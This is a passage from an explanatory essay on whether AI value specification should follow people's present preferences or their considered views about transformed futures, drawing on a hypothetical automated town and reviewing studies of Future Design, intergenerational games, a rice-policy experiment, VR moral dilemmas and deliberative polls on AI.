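# Should AI follow people's present preferences or their considered views about transformed futures?

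## What the question asks

AI developers have to decide what their systems should aim at, and most look to what people want. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the usual assumption that a system that behaves as people prefer will also behave in line with their values. This assumption is less reliable when people have to judge a transformed future, meaning one so different from today in work, lifespan, institutions or minds that everyday experience is a poor guide to living in it. People often give one answer about such a future when asked in passing and another after a detailed scenario has made it vivid. Someone then has to choose which answer the system should follow.

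Researchers disagree about the choice. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against binding AI to people's current values, because a new equilibrium is coming and present choices will shape it. Yet Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moral Change or Noise?* that the standard way to build moral preferences into AI is to ask people once and treat their answers as fixed.

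In a hypothetical town, an AI system could do all the paid work, and the council must tell it whether to go ahead and share out the proceeds. The council surveys residents, and one of them, answering on her phone between errands, says no. Some weeks later she spends a day in a hall that the council has fitted out as the same town fifteen years after automation. Actors play her neighbours, a mock bank statement shows her monthly share, and nobody has to go to work. That afternoon an organiser asks her whether the town chose well, and she says yes. A week later, at home, she is unsure.

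### Four kinds of answer

Her no is a present preference, meaning what a person wants or chooses when asked in ordinary terms and without special preparation. She may believe that earning a living is part of a decent life, or she may just have been annoyed by a self-checkout machine that morning, and the survey records the same no either way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises the same problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike. In this common training method, people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they favour.

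Her yes is an in-scenario answer, meaning something a person says or does while immersed in a described or simulated future, or while speaking as someone who lives there. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose studying future technologies this way, with tools that range from written vignettes to virtual reality to full physical replicas of a future environment. They see value in letting participants stay in character as their future selves, because an abrupt switch to ordinary survey questions could break their immersion. That suits their aim of predicting how people will behave once a technology exists. But the council wants the resident to authorize a decision she will have to live with, and a person who is still in character has not clearly done so. A town without paid work also comes close to a case Rahwan and colleagues warn about, in which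 a technology changes everything at once and participants have the very hard job of imagining both the technology and all its ramifications.

A considered view is the judgement a person holds after engaging with detailed descriptions, hearing objections, leaving the scenario and reflecting. The day in the hall was long and rich in detail, while the survey took ten seconds, but the resident's yes was still an answer given inside the scenario. It becomes her considered view only if she still holds it after reflecting outside the scenario, and so far she has not kept to it. She has not finished the process, though. She has left the hall and thought for a week, but nobody has put to her the objections to the scheme or to her original no.

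A considered view is related to what philosophers call an ideal preference, which Li describes as what people would want if they were rational and informed in an ideal world. Nobody can interview people in that ideal state. Considered views are held by actual people, who may still be ignorant or impatient after reflection, so these views can still be mistaken.

She may also stay unsure however long she thinks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses preferential gaps, where a person prefers neither of two options but does not rate them as equal, because they are good or bad in ways she cannot put on one scale. Its example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedoms. The resident may have a similar gap between free time and being needed. A slightly larger monthly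 share would tip her towards yes if she were merely indifferent, but it may not if she has a preferential gap. A utility function gives each option a single number U, so U(automate) must be greater than, less than or equal to U(keep working). A system built around such a function has to treat her being unsure as either a preference for one option or indifference.

The later preference is what a person would want after living through the change, and nobody in the town has one yet. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to bring it into the design of AI systems. Write τ for the whole course of events and θ<sub>T</sub> for the person's preferences at the end of it. Among the conditions they place on a system's policy is

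D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when looking back from θ<sub>T</sub>, and ε is a tolerance that somebody has to set. They call this reflective endorsement. The phrase more often means a person's approval of a preference, or of the way she came by it, after thinking it over, and that is something the resident could give today. What Kanwal and Tran measure has to wait for the end of the story. By then she will have lived on the system's proceeds for years, so the system will have had a hand in forming the preferences from which she judges it.

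Some of the confusion comes from the word "preference", which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. The resident could enjoy every hour in the hall and still judge automation wrong for the town.

### What the council has to write down

Value specification means choosing and stating what an AI system should aim at. It may take the form of a training objective, a written document or a rule for consulting people. The council's instruction is a small example, and AI companies write much longer ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company maintains a public framework for its models' behaviour, including which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that their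 help should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

For most requests, those two demands call for the same response, but they may call for different ones in the resident's case. Treating her as an adult who can decide suggests accepting her no, while caring about her deep interests gives at least some reason to find out what her answer is based on.

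OpenAI holds that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values, though it grants that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules where success has an objective test, as in mathematics. A very good forecaster could tell the council how many residents would move away and how many would take up the cello, but somebody would still have to decide whether the survey answer or the doubt a week later should govern. If the council simply runs the survey and passes on the result, it has chosen present preferences. Kanwal and Tran warn that fitting a system to a snapshot of changing preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

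How much the choice matters depends on what people can undo afterwards. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never thought to rule out. The harm is limited to one bad trip. In the town, once the bakers and nurses have stopped work, training courses end and young people never learn the trades. If residents vote five years later to bring these back, they cannot do so quickly.

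Both companies' documents show concern about irreversible mistakes. OpenAI lists minimising irreversible actions among the things a model should weigh, along with doing the task quickly and well. It also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own. Askell and Carlsmith write that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does need to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

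The council cannot solve its problem by waiting for better information. Rahwan and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which people have the best chance to shape a technology's effects when they know least about them. Before automation, the council can still say no, but the resident has not yet formed her later preference. After fifteen years she can report it, but by then saying no has become very expensive.

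### Three readings of the gap

Psychologists have often gotten people to give conflicting answers, like the resident's no and her yes, and nobody can tell from the conflict alone what caused it.

Her change of mind may be a correction. Perhaps she had assumed that her share would barely cover the rent until she saw the mock bank statement. On this reading she still wants the same things, say security and company, but has a better idea of which option provides them. An AI system should then follow her better-informed answer, as a travel agent would on finding that a client had misread the timetable. But someone on the council's staff chose the figure on the statement, so she has learned what the organisers expect, and the correction is only as good as their forecast. The same caution applies to any scenario. Her doubt a week later may also be a correction, if by then she has noticed that nobody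 in the hall was ill or lonely.

The gap may instead arise because she had no settled preference about a town without paid work until somebody asked her. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes a contrary article of faith among students of judgement, that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions which careful, neutral questioning can bring out. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) sets out the alternatives with an old baseball joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic sides with the third, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers or surgical treatments. People build these preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a master list, and the result depends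 on the wording, the time available and the form in which they have to reply.

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) starts from the premise that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must derive specific preferences from more basic values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling this process in steps: a person evaluates the options under each of her values separately, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. The resident probably skipped the weighing when she answered the survey, and in the hall the organisers did some of it for her by presenting the leisure and leaving other things out.

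If the gap is a construction, an AI system has no earlier, truer answer to recover, but the council can judge how she formed the preference. Slovic quotes an argument he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that people who design such surveys resemble architects more than archaeologists, "working to build a defensible expression of value". He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's comparison with informed consent in medicine. A doctor who explains the options helps form the patient's preference, and should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient, though MacLean offers no simple rule for doing this.

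*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes a hopeful view of the same process and proposes that language models guide users through reflection to turn latent values into concrete preferences. But as Kanwal and Tran put it, elicitation is itself an intervention. If the town's AI system designs the day in the hall and then acts on what the resident says there, it helps produce the answers it is supposed to follow.

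Finally, the gap may be a distortion caused by how the choice was presented. The hall was warm, the actors were charming and the script had no quarrels in it. The clearest kind of distortion is a framing effect, where the answer changes because the same facts are presented differently. The day in the hall is a less clear case because it also gave her new facts, or supposed facts, and what she learned may explain part of the change. The survey may have distorted her answer too. "Would you give up your job to a machine?" is worded in a way that encourages people to say no, and part of her resistance may be attachment to the present simply because it is the present. On this reading, the AI system should disregard any answer that the presentation distorted. If both answers were distorted, it has no usable answer yet and the council should ask again in a different way.

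Keswani and colleagues make a similar distinction for moral judgements. They want AI to take account of changes that come from reflection and to ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. They explain that this is hard to do because a person who relies on fewer considerations each time she answers may be getting tired, or may have worked out what matters to her, and her choices can look the same in both cases. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The council should probably do the same, though the resident may have more than one reason for saying yes. She learned the size of her share, pictured an ordinary Tuesday without work for the first time, and liked the man who played her neighbour, and any of these may have influenced her answer.

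## Answers given from the standpoint of an imagined future

Researchers in Japan already run exercises of this kind in real towns, using a method they call Future Design. *Praxis of Future Design*, from the Canon Institute for Global Studies, traces the method to Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who came up with it at Osaka University in 2012. Some or all of the participants become an "imaginary future generation". They speak as people living several decades from now and argue for what those people need.

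Saijo wanted to give people who are not yet born a stand-in at today's meetings, whereas the council wants to know what its own residents want. Both need to know what happens to people's answers when they speak from an imagined future and then return to the present.

*Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2019) describes a full run of the method in Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people. The organisers wrote to 1,000 people chosen at random from the resident register and took the first 26 who accepted. They formed four groups, which met three times in early 2017 for two and a half hours each time. Two groups had to propose a vision for the town's public housing in 2050, and the other two did the same for its public facilities. All four groups had information on locations, building costs and running costs.

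In January, participants spoke as themselves. In February, the organisers asked them to "time-travel" to 2050 without ageing, so that a seventy-year-old woman would speak as a seventy-year-old living in 2050, not as someone imagining her grandchildren. Participants wore happi coats, which are festival jackets, when they spoke as future people. They described daily life and industry in the Yahaba of 2050 before discussing policy. In March, each group could choose its standpoint, but it had to give reasons for its proposals and leave advice for the next generation.

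The residents filled in a questionnaire after every session, and some of their answers changed. Agreement that Yahaba would be a comfortable place to live in 2050 rose from 3.72 to 4.00 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. Agreement that people of today are responsible for the issues under debate averaged 3.25 after the session in role and 4.00 after the last one. But six of the 26 residents did not answer the final questionnaire, and Hara and colleagues had no comparison group, so the residents may have come to think better of the town just from spending three long evenings with their neighbours.

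### One advocate in a group of three

The experiment in *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) included a comparison group and paid participants according to their choices. Groups of three students had to agree on option A or B and divide the money among themselves. The first group in a sequence received 3,600 yen for A or 2,700 yen for B. Choosing A cut both of the next group's amounts by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. Repeatedly choosing A therefore reduced the payment each time, whereas every group would receive 2,700 yen if all chose B.

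In some sequences, one of the three students drew a card with an instruction to negotiate for later groups, although that student was still paid from the current group's money. Groups with such an advocate chose B, the sustainable option, in 21 of 35 decisions (60%). Groups without one chose it in 7 of 25 (28%). The 60% is a share of group decisions, although the paper's abstract describes it as "60% of participants".

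The difference matters because a group can change its decision while everyone in it goes on wanting the same thing. Suppose that each student favours B with probability 0.28, independently of the others, and that the majority decides. Without an advocate, the probability that B wins is

3 × (0.28)² × 0.72 + (0.28)³ ≈ 0.19.

If one member always votes for B, it takes only one of the other two to carry the decision, and the probability becomes

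1 − (0.72)² ≈ 0.48.

The rise in this example is nearly as large as the one in the experiment, even though nobody has changed their mind, so we can't infer individual preferences from the group result. The example doesn't reconstruct what happened in the experiment, where students in the ordinary groups mostly agreed with each other and about three in ten advocates ended up supporting A.

Kamijo and colleagues also had coders note the last opinion each student voiced before the decision. Of the ordinary members who sat with an advocate, 54% favored B, compared with 28% of students in groups without one. So the advocates probably did more than add a vote. But the students voiced these opinions while negotiating with someone instructed to press for B, and nobody asked them in private, before or afterwards, what they would have chosen. Some may have changed their minds and others may just have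 given in. The researchers also worry that Japanese students taking instructions from professors felt pressure to comply. In field games with the general public in Bangladesh, adding an imaginary future person did not help.

The game also barely involved the future. Its instructions never mentioned generations, and the people who stood to gain were other students who had come for the same experiment. The results are some evidence about fairness to whoever comes next, but very little about how people would judge a changed world.

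The Bangladesh result led researchers to a different exercise, called "future ahead and back". Shahen, Kotani and Saijo tested it in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021) on students who chose alone. Each student imagined being the next person in the sequence and stated which option she wanted the current person to pick. She then returned to her own position and picked one herself, knowing that one of her 36 choices would determine her pay. The 42 students who did this took the sustainable option 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.7% for 55 students who chose without the exercise.

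This comes closer to a change in what individuals choose, because no advocate took part and students made the decision that counted after they had left the imagined position. The 3,492 choices are weaker evidence than the same number of independent choices would be, since one person's choices tend to resemble each other. When Shahen and colleagues compared people instead of choices, the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.072). Judging by how they split money with a stranger, the students who did the exercise were also less generous to begin with, which should have made the measured effect smaller. A regression that adjusts for this and for the repeated choices estimates the effect at about 16 percentage points.

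Shahen and colleagues suggest that the result may come from empathy or from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting positions. A student who has just asked someone else to make a sacrifice may find it awkward to refuse the same sacrifice a minute later. If so, her final choice is partly an effort to stay consistent with what she said in the role. The resident might say yes when leaving the hall for that reason alone.

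### Rice policy, seen from 2053

*Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production* (Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to the council's problem, because it asked about a real policy and had people stop imagining themselves in the future before they gave their final answer.

They recruited 153 Japanese consumers through a survey company. About a week before the discussion, each received a written account of rice in Japanese life and a link to a ten-minute video, which set out four policies:

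- Option 1 accepts that people are eating less rice and lets production shrink.
- Option 2 also accepts the decline, but keeps farmland in a state that could grow food again in an emergency.
- Option 3 uses digital technology to hold the area of rice paddies at its 2023 level.
- Option 4 expands production and demand through an overhaul of farm policy, at the price of closing small farms.

Participants studied this material and chose their favourite option. They then met online, mostly in teams of four, and talked for thirty minutes. The control teams discussed which option was best for "us" to choose in 2023 as a first step towards 2053. The treatment teams discussed which option they, in 2053, wanted the people of 2023 to have chosen, and had to begin every statement with "Now, in 2053". These teams had also done a ten-minute warm-up in which they composed messages to the people of the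 1980s about that decade's dispute over record rental shops.

Afterwards the organisers told the treatment teams that the role was over, and everyone filled in the last questionnaire as a person living in 2023 rather than as someone in the scenario. These final answers are still not quite considered views, because participants gave them on the same day and the treatment teams had heard objections only from others playing the same part.

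The table shows how many people favoured each option.

| | Treatment, before | Treatment, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
| Option 3 | 23 | 18 | 22 | 25 |
| Option 4 | 40 | 50 | 31 | 35 |

Support for option 4, the most drastic, rose from 51.9% to 64.9% in the treatment group and from 39.7% to 44.9% in the control group. The changes are 13.0 and 5.2 points, so the difference between them is 7.8 points, or about six people in a group of 77. (The control percentages are out of 78 although the counts add up to 76. Using 76 makes the difference 7.7.)

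Nakagawa and colleagues' main statistic looks more impressive. Their regression on the options people chose gives an odds ratio of 2.12 for the treatment, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 4.04. Among people of the same sex and age who were equally active in helping younger people, a trait the researchers call generativity, those who had spoken as if from 2053 had about twice the odds of choosing a higher-numbered option.

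But the regression lists no control for what each person had chosen before the discussion. Going by the counts, the odds of favouring option 4 were already about 1.6 times as high in the treatment group before the discussion and about 2.2 times as high at the end, so more than half of the final gap was there from the start.

Other ways of counting show an even smaller difference between the groups that the role could explain. In the treatment group, 18 people moved to a higher-numbered option and 7 to a lower one. In the control group, 19 moved up and 8 moved down, so the net upward movement was 11 people in each group. If the options are treated as evenly spaced steps, the average choice rose by 0.17 of a step in the treatment group and 0.14 in the control group. Nakagawa and colleagues point out that the upward movement was significant at the 5% level in the treatment group and only at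 the 10% level in the control group. With counts this similar, that contrast is almost no evidence about whether the role had an effect. The groups differ mainly in where people ended up, as option 3 lost supporters in the treatment group and gained some in the control group.

About a third of the people in each group changed their answer, far more than one would guess from the net figures. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue that asking whether deliberation polarises people, as is usual, leaves out whether it reshuffles their opinions. Some of the reshuffling in the rice experiment may only be response instability, in which people answer the same question differently when asked again.

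To test whether people's values had shifted, the researchers also asked which consideration should come first in each of six pairs. Among participants low in generativity, those in the treatment group gave somewhat more weight to food security and rice culture, relative to ease of action in 2023. Nakagawa and colleagues take this as evidence of a longer-term perspective. But both results are significant only at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in the twelve comparisons made.

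Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence on how long the effects last. The resident began to doubt her "yes" within a week, but no one followed up with the rice consumers a week later.

The briefing material also made the choice too easy for anyone speaking from 2053. It rated the four options on how easily Japan could act in 2023, and on rice culture, the environment and food security in 2053. Option 4 received top marks on all three 2053 criteria and no marks for ease. For such a speaker, the costs are thirty years in the past, and the small farmers who bore them are not in the discussion. The council's hall has the same flaw, because there the layoffs and the arguments about who gets what are already over, but the resident would have to live through them first.

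### Information, discussion and role

Besides speaking from an imagined future, people in these exercises learn facts and listen to each other, and either could change their answers even without the role-play.

The rice experiment separates some of these effects. Both groups had read the material and watched the video before they first chose, so the starting figures already include any effect of the information, and the experiment can't measure it. The control group's 5.2-point shift reflects discussion and being asked twice. The treatment teams' further 7.8 points, if they are not due to chance, reflect the role together with the warm-up about the 1980s, which only those teams did.

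Deliberative polls measure the combined effect of information and discussion, without asking participants to play people from the future. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the outcome as a hypothetical public will, meaning what people would think if they were better informed and had deliberated, and notes that participants still choose among options that somebody else has drawn up. Because participants speak as themselves throughout, their final answers are better candidates for considered views than answers given in the role of a future person.

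Several of these polls have dealt with AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, who discussed how proactive and how human-like AI agents should be. Another 1,033 people answered both surveys without deliberating. According to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, the two groups had similar attitudes to AI at the outset, a similarity the rice experiment lacked. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll, also with control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions.

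A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about what AI agents should be allowed to do. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern. Neither summary includes before-and-after percentages, so there is no figure to compare with the 7.8 points from the rice experiment.

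A short survey would have recorded a yes or a no and missed the condition in "Yes, provided I approve the last step." The resident might similarly say she would accept automation if the training courses stayed open. A citizens' assembly gives people more room for such answers because the members write the proposals themselves. At a Swiss assembly on AI in 2025, organised around four days of deliberation, 40 people produced 20 proposals, according to the technical university EPFL.

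These events all dealt with near-term AI products and rules. Their methods could be used to consult people about a town without paid work, but their results provide no evidence of how people would judge one.

It is also unclear how much playing the role of a future person adds to simply thinking about the future. Qin, Zeng and Que (2025), in *Time preference and intergenerational attitudes on climate change*, describe an online experiment with 1,157 participants, of whom they analysed 965. One group did a version of future ahead and back, in which they wrote about life in 2060, asked the present generation for a donation on behalf of the future one, and then decided as themselves how much to give. Another group imagined a trip to the future, guided by questions about the air, the traffic and the faces of passers-by. A third wrote a letter to a child or relative who would be living in 2060.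 The control group did none of these.

The exercises made almost no difference to the attitudes people expressed at the end. Their combined effect on willingness to pay or consume less to limit climate change was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.078. Yet *Does future framing affect people's contribution to climate change mitigation?* (Qin, Wang and Zhang, 2024) reports that all three exercises raised donations in what appears to be the same experiment. The control group gave about 28 on average, and the exercises added between 5.0 and 5.7. Timing may explain the mismatch, since people donated straight after the exercise and answered the attitude questions later. The exercises may also have led people to give more without changing what they believed.

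The letter-writers, who wrote as themselves from the present, increased their donations by about as much as the people who had spoken for 2060. That suggests the role is not essential. But the letter-writers also had a future person in mind, so a proper test needs another group that thinks about the subject without addressing anyone in the future. Shrum (2021) used a design of this kind in *The salience of future impacts and the willingness to pay*, with an essay on climate change, a letter to the future and a control group.

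### Reporting a preference or performing one

Suppose a participant speaking as if from 2053 says that everyone is glad the country rebuilt its rice industry. She may be reporting what she would want if she lived then, or she may be playing a part and saying what she thinks a person from 2053 should say. Her words would be the same in both cases.

A transcript in Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues (2020), *What do people say when they become "future people"?*, shows how the second can come about. Thirty people, most of them residents, met in Yahaba in 2018 and talked for an hour as themselves, then for an hour as people of 2048. Early in the second hour, one participant said it would be a little sad if the town's new college students and its older residents were still living apart in thirty years, and hoped people would build warmer relations now. The secretary reminded the group that it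 was already 2048, and the facilitator recast the hope as a regret, something "I" should have done thirty years ago. Another participant then said that nobody had put up tall buildings thirty years ago, "so the mountain remains!", and the facilitator replied, "You are talking well now."

After that, people kept making remarks of the same form, saying they were glad to have built a sports ground for the elderly or to have kept the old school field for festivals. Three students not otherwise involved in the study rated how far each participant looked back on the present in this way, and at least two of them judged that each of the group's seven members did so. In the other three groups, which had the same instructions, all three raters judged that 16 of 23 participants did not do it at all. Hiromitsu and colleagues infer that people had learned a type of utterance and that the setting strongly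 affects who adopts it.

The staff partly shaped the form of the answers but not their content, since nobody on the staff had mentioned the mountain. Across the four groups, people speaking as themselves talked more about buses and facilities, while people speaking from 2048 talked more about landscape, farming and disaster prevention. Care for the elderly and for children came up about equally in both hours. Residents presumably valued the mountain all along but did not think to mention it when they were thinking about the bus service. If the role reminds people of things they already care about, it is useful even if nobody believes the year is 2048.

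The first participant's remark is also more useful than the facilitator's version of it. The council can learn from "I would be sad if this happened" what the speaker cares about and under what conditions. A speaker who expresses regret as if from 2048 has to assume that the event happened, and nobody knows whether it will.

People find it harder to avoid performing when the future they imagine is stranger. *The future of ammonia use in 30 years* describes five nitrogen scientists who tried to speak from the 2050s about ammonia as a fuel. Although this was their own subject, some of them had trouble telling stories about an unpredictable future that rested on arbitrary assumptions. Participants who speak fluently in such an exercise do not necessarily know more. Yahaba's residents could at least draw on a mountain they had seen, but hardly anyone in the council's town knows what fifteen years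 without paid work are like. In the hall, the resident would have to rely on the organisers for most of her material.

The council could still use what people say in the hall. If several of them, speaking from the imagined future, mention that they miss being needed, the organisers can ask the resident at home whether being needed matters to her.

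## How immersion, wording and attachment to the present change answers

The hall may have influenced the resident simply by surrounding her with one version of the future. The wording of the survey and her attachment to her current life may have influenced her answer of no. Researchers have studied all three influences, but mostly in scenarios about runaway trolleys and pleasure machines rather than automated towns.

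### Acting inside a simulation

Most experiments that compare a described situation with a simulated one use moral dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people who read about this case disapprove of pushing him.

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave the footbridge dilemma to 20 people as text and to another 20 in virtual reality. The readers said whether pushing the man was morally acceptable and whether they would do it. The others stood on a virtual bridge behind the man, heard the train approach and saw five people on the track, who began to shout for help. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. Of the readers, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 70% of the people in virtual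 reality pushed him.

Thirty-five of these 40 participants were women, and most or all were students. Francis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 30 in each condition, and the gap was about as large. In virtual reality 63% pushed, while 10% of readers said they would. The joystick doesn't seem to be the cause, because another 40 people answered written dilemmas much the same way with a joystick as with a keyboard.

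But the simulation differed from the text in other ways. A voice told participants that "if you want to save the people you could push the large person", and added that if they were going to do it they should do it now, but that it was their choice. Shortly before, they had practised pushing a virtual object. People in experiments often try to work out what the experimenter wants, so participants could easily have concluded that they were meant to push, and they also knew that nobody would die.

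Ramirez and LaBarge (2020), in *Ethical Issues with Simulating the Bridge Problem in VR*, argue that it is practically impossible to simulate this dilemma properly. For example, a text can stipulate that the man's body will stop the trolley. Participants in a headset see a man and a train, and have to trust the voice telling them that his body will stop it.

In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) had the same people judge four dilemmas in text and act in simulations of them on an ordinary monitor, with an average of 102 days between the sessions. The dilemmas were milder, such as whether to divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. On average, the 34 people in the analysis chose to sacrifice one person to save several in 76% of the text dilemmas and 95% of the simulations.

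The size of the gap depended on which version people did first. Of the 19 who began with text, 11 chose the sacrifice more often in the simulations and none chose it less often. Of the 15 who began with the simulations, 4 chose it more often there and 1 less often. Patil and colleagues suggest that people wanted to stay consistent with what they had done in the more upsetting version, so their simulated choices influenced their text answers months later more than text answers influenced later simulated choices.

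The resident took the survey first and visited the hall afterwards, the order that produced the larger change. Someone who went to the hall first might have said yes on the phone as well. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two orders falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), and about half the participants had no room to change in the expected direction because they chose the sacrifice in every dilemma, written or simulated. Steadier answers in the simulation would not prove that those answers were better, since a simulation that pushes everyone the same way will also produce steady answers.

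It isn't clear why people choose differently in simulations. Patil and colleagues had expected people to make fewer sacrifices there, on the theory that strong emotion makes people refuse to do harm. Participants' skin conductance rose more in the simulations, which suggests they were more aroused, but they made more sacrifices. To explain this, the researchers turned to the psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach value both to actions, such as pushing someone, and to outcomes, such as five deaths. Perhaps seeing the possible victims on the screen gives the outcomes more weight.

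Maćkiewicz, Wodowski and Andrusiewicz (2023), in *Why do people seem to be more utilitarian in VR*, tested this explanation in two new virtual reality studies. They found the same shift towards sacrificing one person, but concluded that the visibility of the harm doesn't adequately explain it. They also argue that Cushman's theory doesn't predict the shift. The effect looks fairly robust, but nobody has established its cause, so researchers can't say whether simulation helps people grasp what is at stake or just puts them under pressure.

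Niforatos and Vourvopoulos (2020) ran two studies with 60 people in total, comparing paper and virtual versions of the trolley problem and of a dilemma about a mad bomber. The virtual versions encouraged people to save the greater number, but they also amplified biases such as sparing the young and seeking retribution. This counts against the view that immersion simply helps people understand the situation better, because better understanding would not obviously make them keener on retribution.

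Immersion can also change the reasons people give for their answers. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021), 107 participants explained their thinking after a dilemma. They appealed more often to abstract principles, and to consequences for themselves such as breaking the law, after reading it on paper than after experiencing it in virtual reality. The council might want to hear both kinds of reasoning. A resident might think about fairness when she reads the survey and about her neighbours when she is in the hall. She has not contradicted herself, even if she answers no and then yes.

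None of these simulations had real victims. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, got closer to real stakes by letting participants keep money in exchange for electric shocks to another person. To make this believable, they had participants meet the person, see the room where the shocks would happen and receive a sample shock. People kept more money in the real version than in the hypothetical one. Patil and colleagues report that this work also found that people's judgements differed more from their real behaviour when the situation was described in less detail.

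This is good evidence that people's answers to a bare description predict their behaviour poorly. But hardly anyone would conclude that an AI system should learn how much pain is acceptable by studying the choices of the people who took the money. Many of those people might prefer it to learn from what they had said beforehand. A realistic setting can show what someone will do without showing whether she approves of it.

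The psychologist Domurat sensibly suggests that immersion is useful when the decision under study depends on something that a standard task leaves out, such as the viewpoint from which a person acts, the emotions in the situation or the presence of other people. How vivid the simulation looks doesn't matter. The resident has to judge what an empty Tuesday and the company of neighbours would be like, so she can learn something in the hall that she can't learn from the survey. The actors' charm is irrelevant to her judgement because they are there only for the simulation.

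### Simulating a technology before it exists

Rahwan and colleagues propose experiments that simulate future technologies, an approach they call "science fiction science". Experimenters vary one feature of the simulated future at a time and measure what people think and do. Unlike trolleys and bridges, these technologies don't exist yet, so people have little idea how the technologies would work.

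In their own work on self-driving cars, for example, they asked people which road users a car should spare when it can't avoid a crash. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible when they answered as citizens, but preferred cars that protected their passengers when they answered as consumers. The technology was the same in both cases, so even a well-designed study of a future technology can produce two answers, depending on whether people think about the rules for everyone or about their own purchase. The council's resident also has both roles, since she would receive a monthly share and live in a town where everybody else received one.

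Researchers usually ask whether a laboratory result holds in the real world. Studies of future technology have no real-world case to compare with yet, and may never have one. Rahwan and colleagues therefore speak of prospective validity, the extent to which a result will match what people do once the technology arrives. They warn that participants may not behave as future users would, and that the simulated technology may differ from the one engineers eventually build. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. They cite surveys from about twenty years ago as a mistaken forecast, because the surveys asked how comfortable people would be with using nanotechnology to improve their mental capacities, and nanotechnology developed in other directions.

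Better simulations mostly help with how participants respond to short descriptions. People fill the gaps themselves, sometimes from science fiction they know. One person answering the council's survey may picture a long holiday, and another a film in which machines take over. A simulation in a hall or through a headset gives everyone roughly the same picture, which makes their answers easier to compare.

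Immersion doesn't make the picture any more accurate than the council's forecast. Rahwan and colleagues worry that elaborate simulations could create demand effects, in which participants respond to what the experimenters seem to expect. Organisers who build more of the future have more chances to reveal which future they prefer.

Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose modest topics. The technology should be fairly near, ideally with at least a small-scale prototype, and its effects should appear quickly enough for an experiment to capture them. They consider treatments that let people live for centuries too disruptive. They don't want researchers to avoid AI, but they recommend breaking it down into narrower uses such as self-driving or medical triage.

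The council could follow this advice by simulating a single automated bakery, or by paying some residents to take three months off. Residents' answers would probably be more reliable, but they would address smaller questions than the one the council has to settle. A baker who enjoys three months off while her friends are still working and her job is waiting for her has not learned what life is like when nobody has a job to go back to.

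### Asking about plenty in different words

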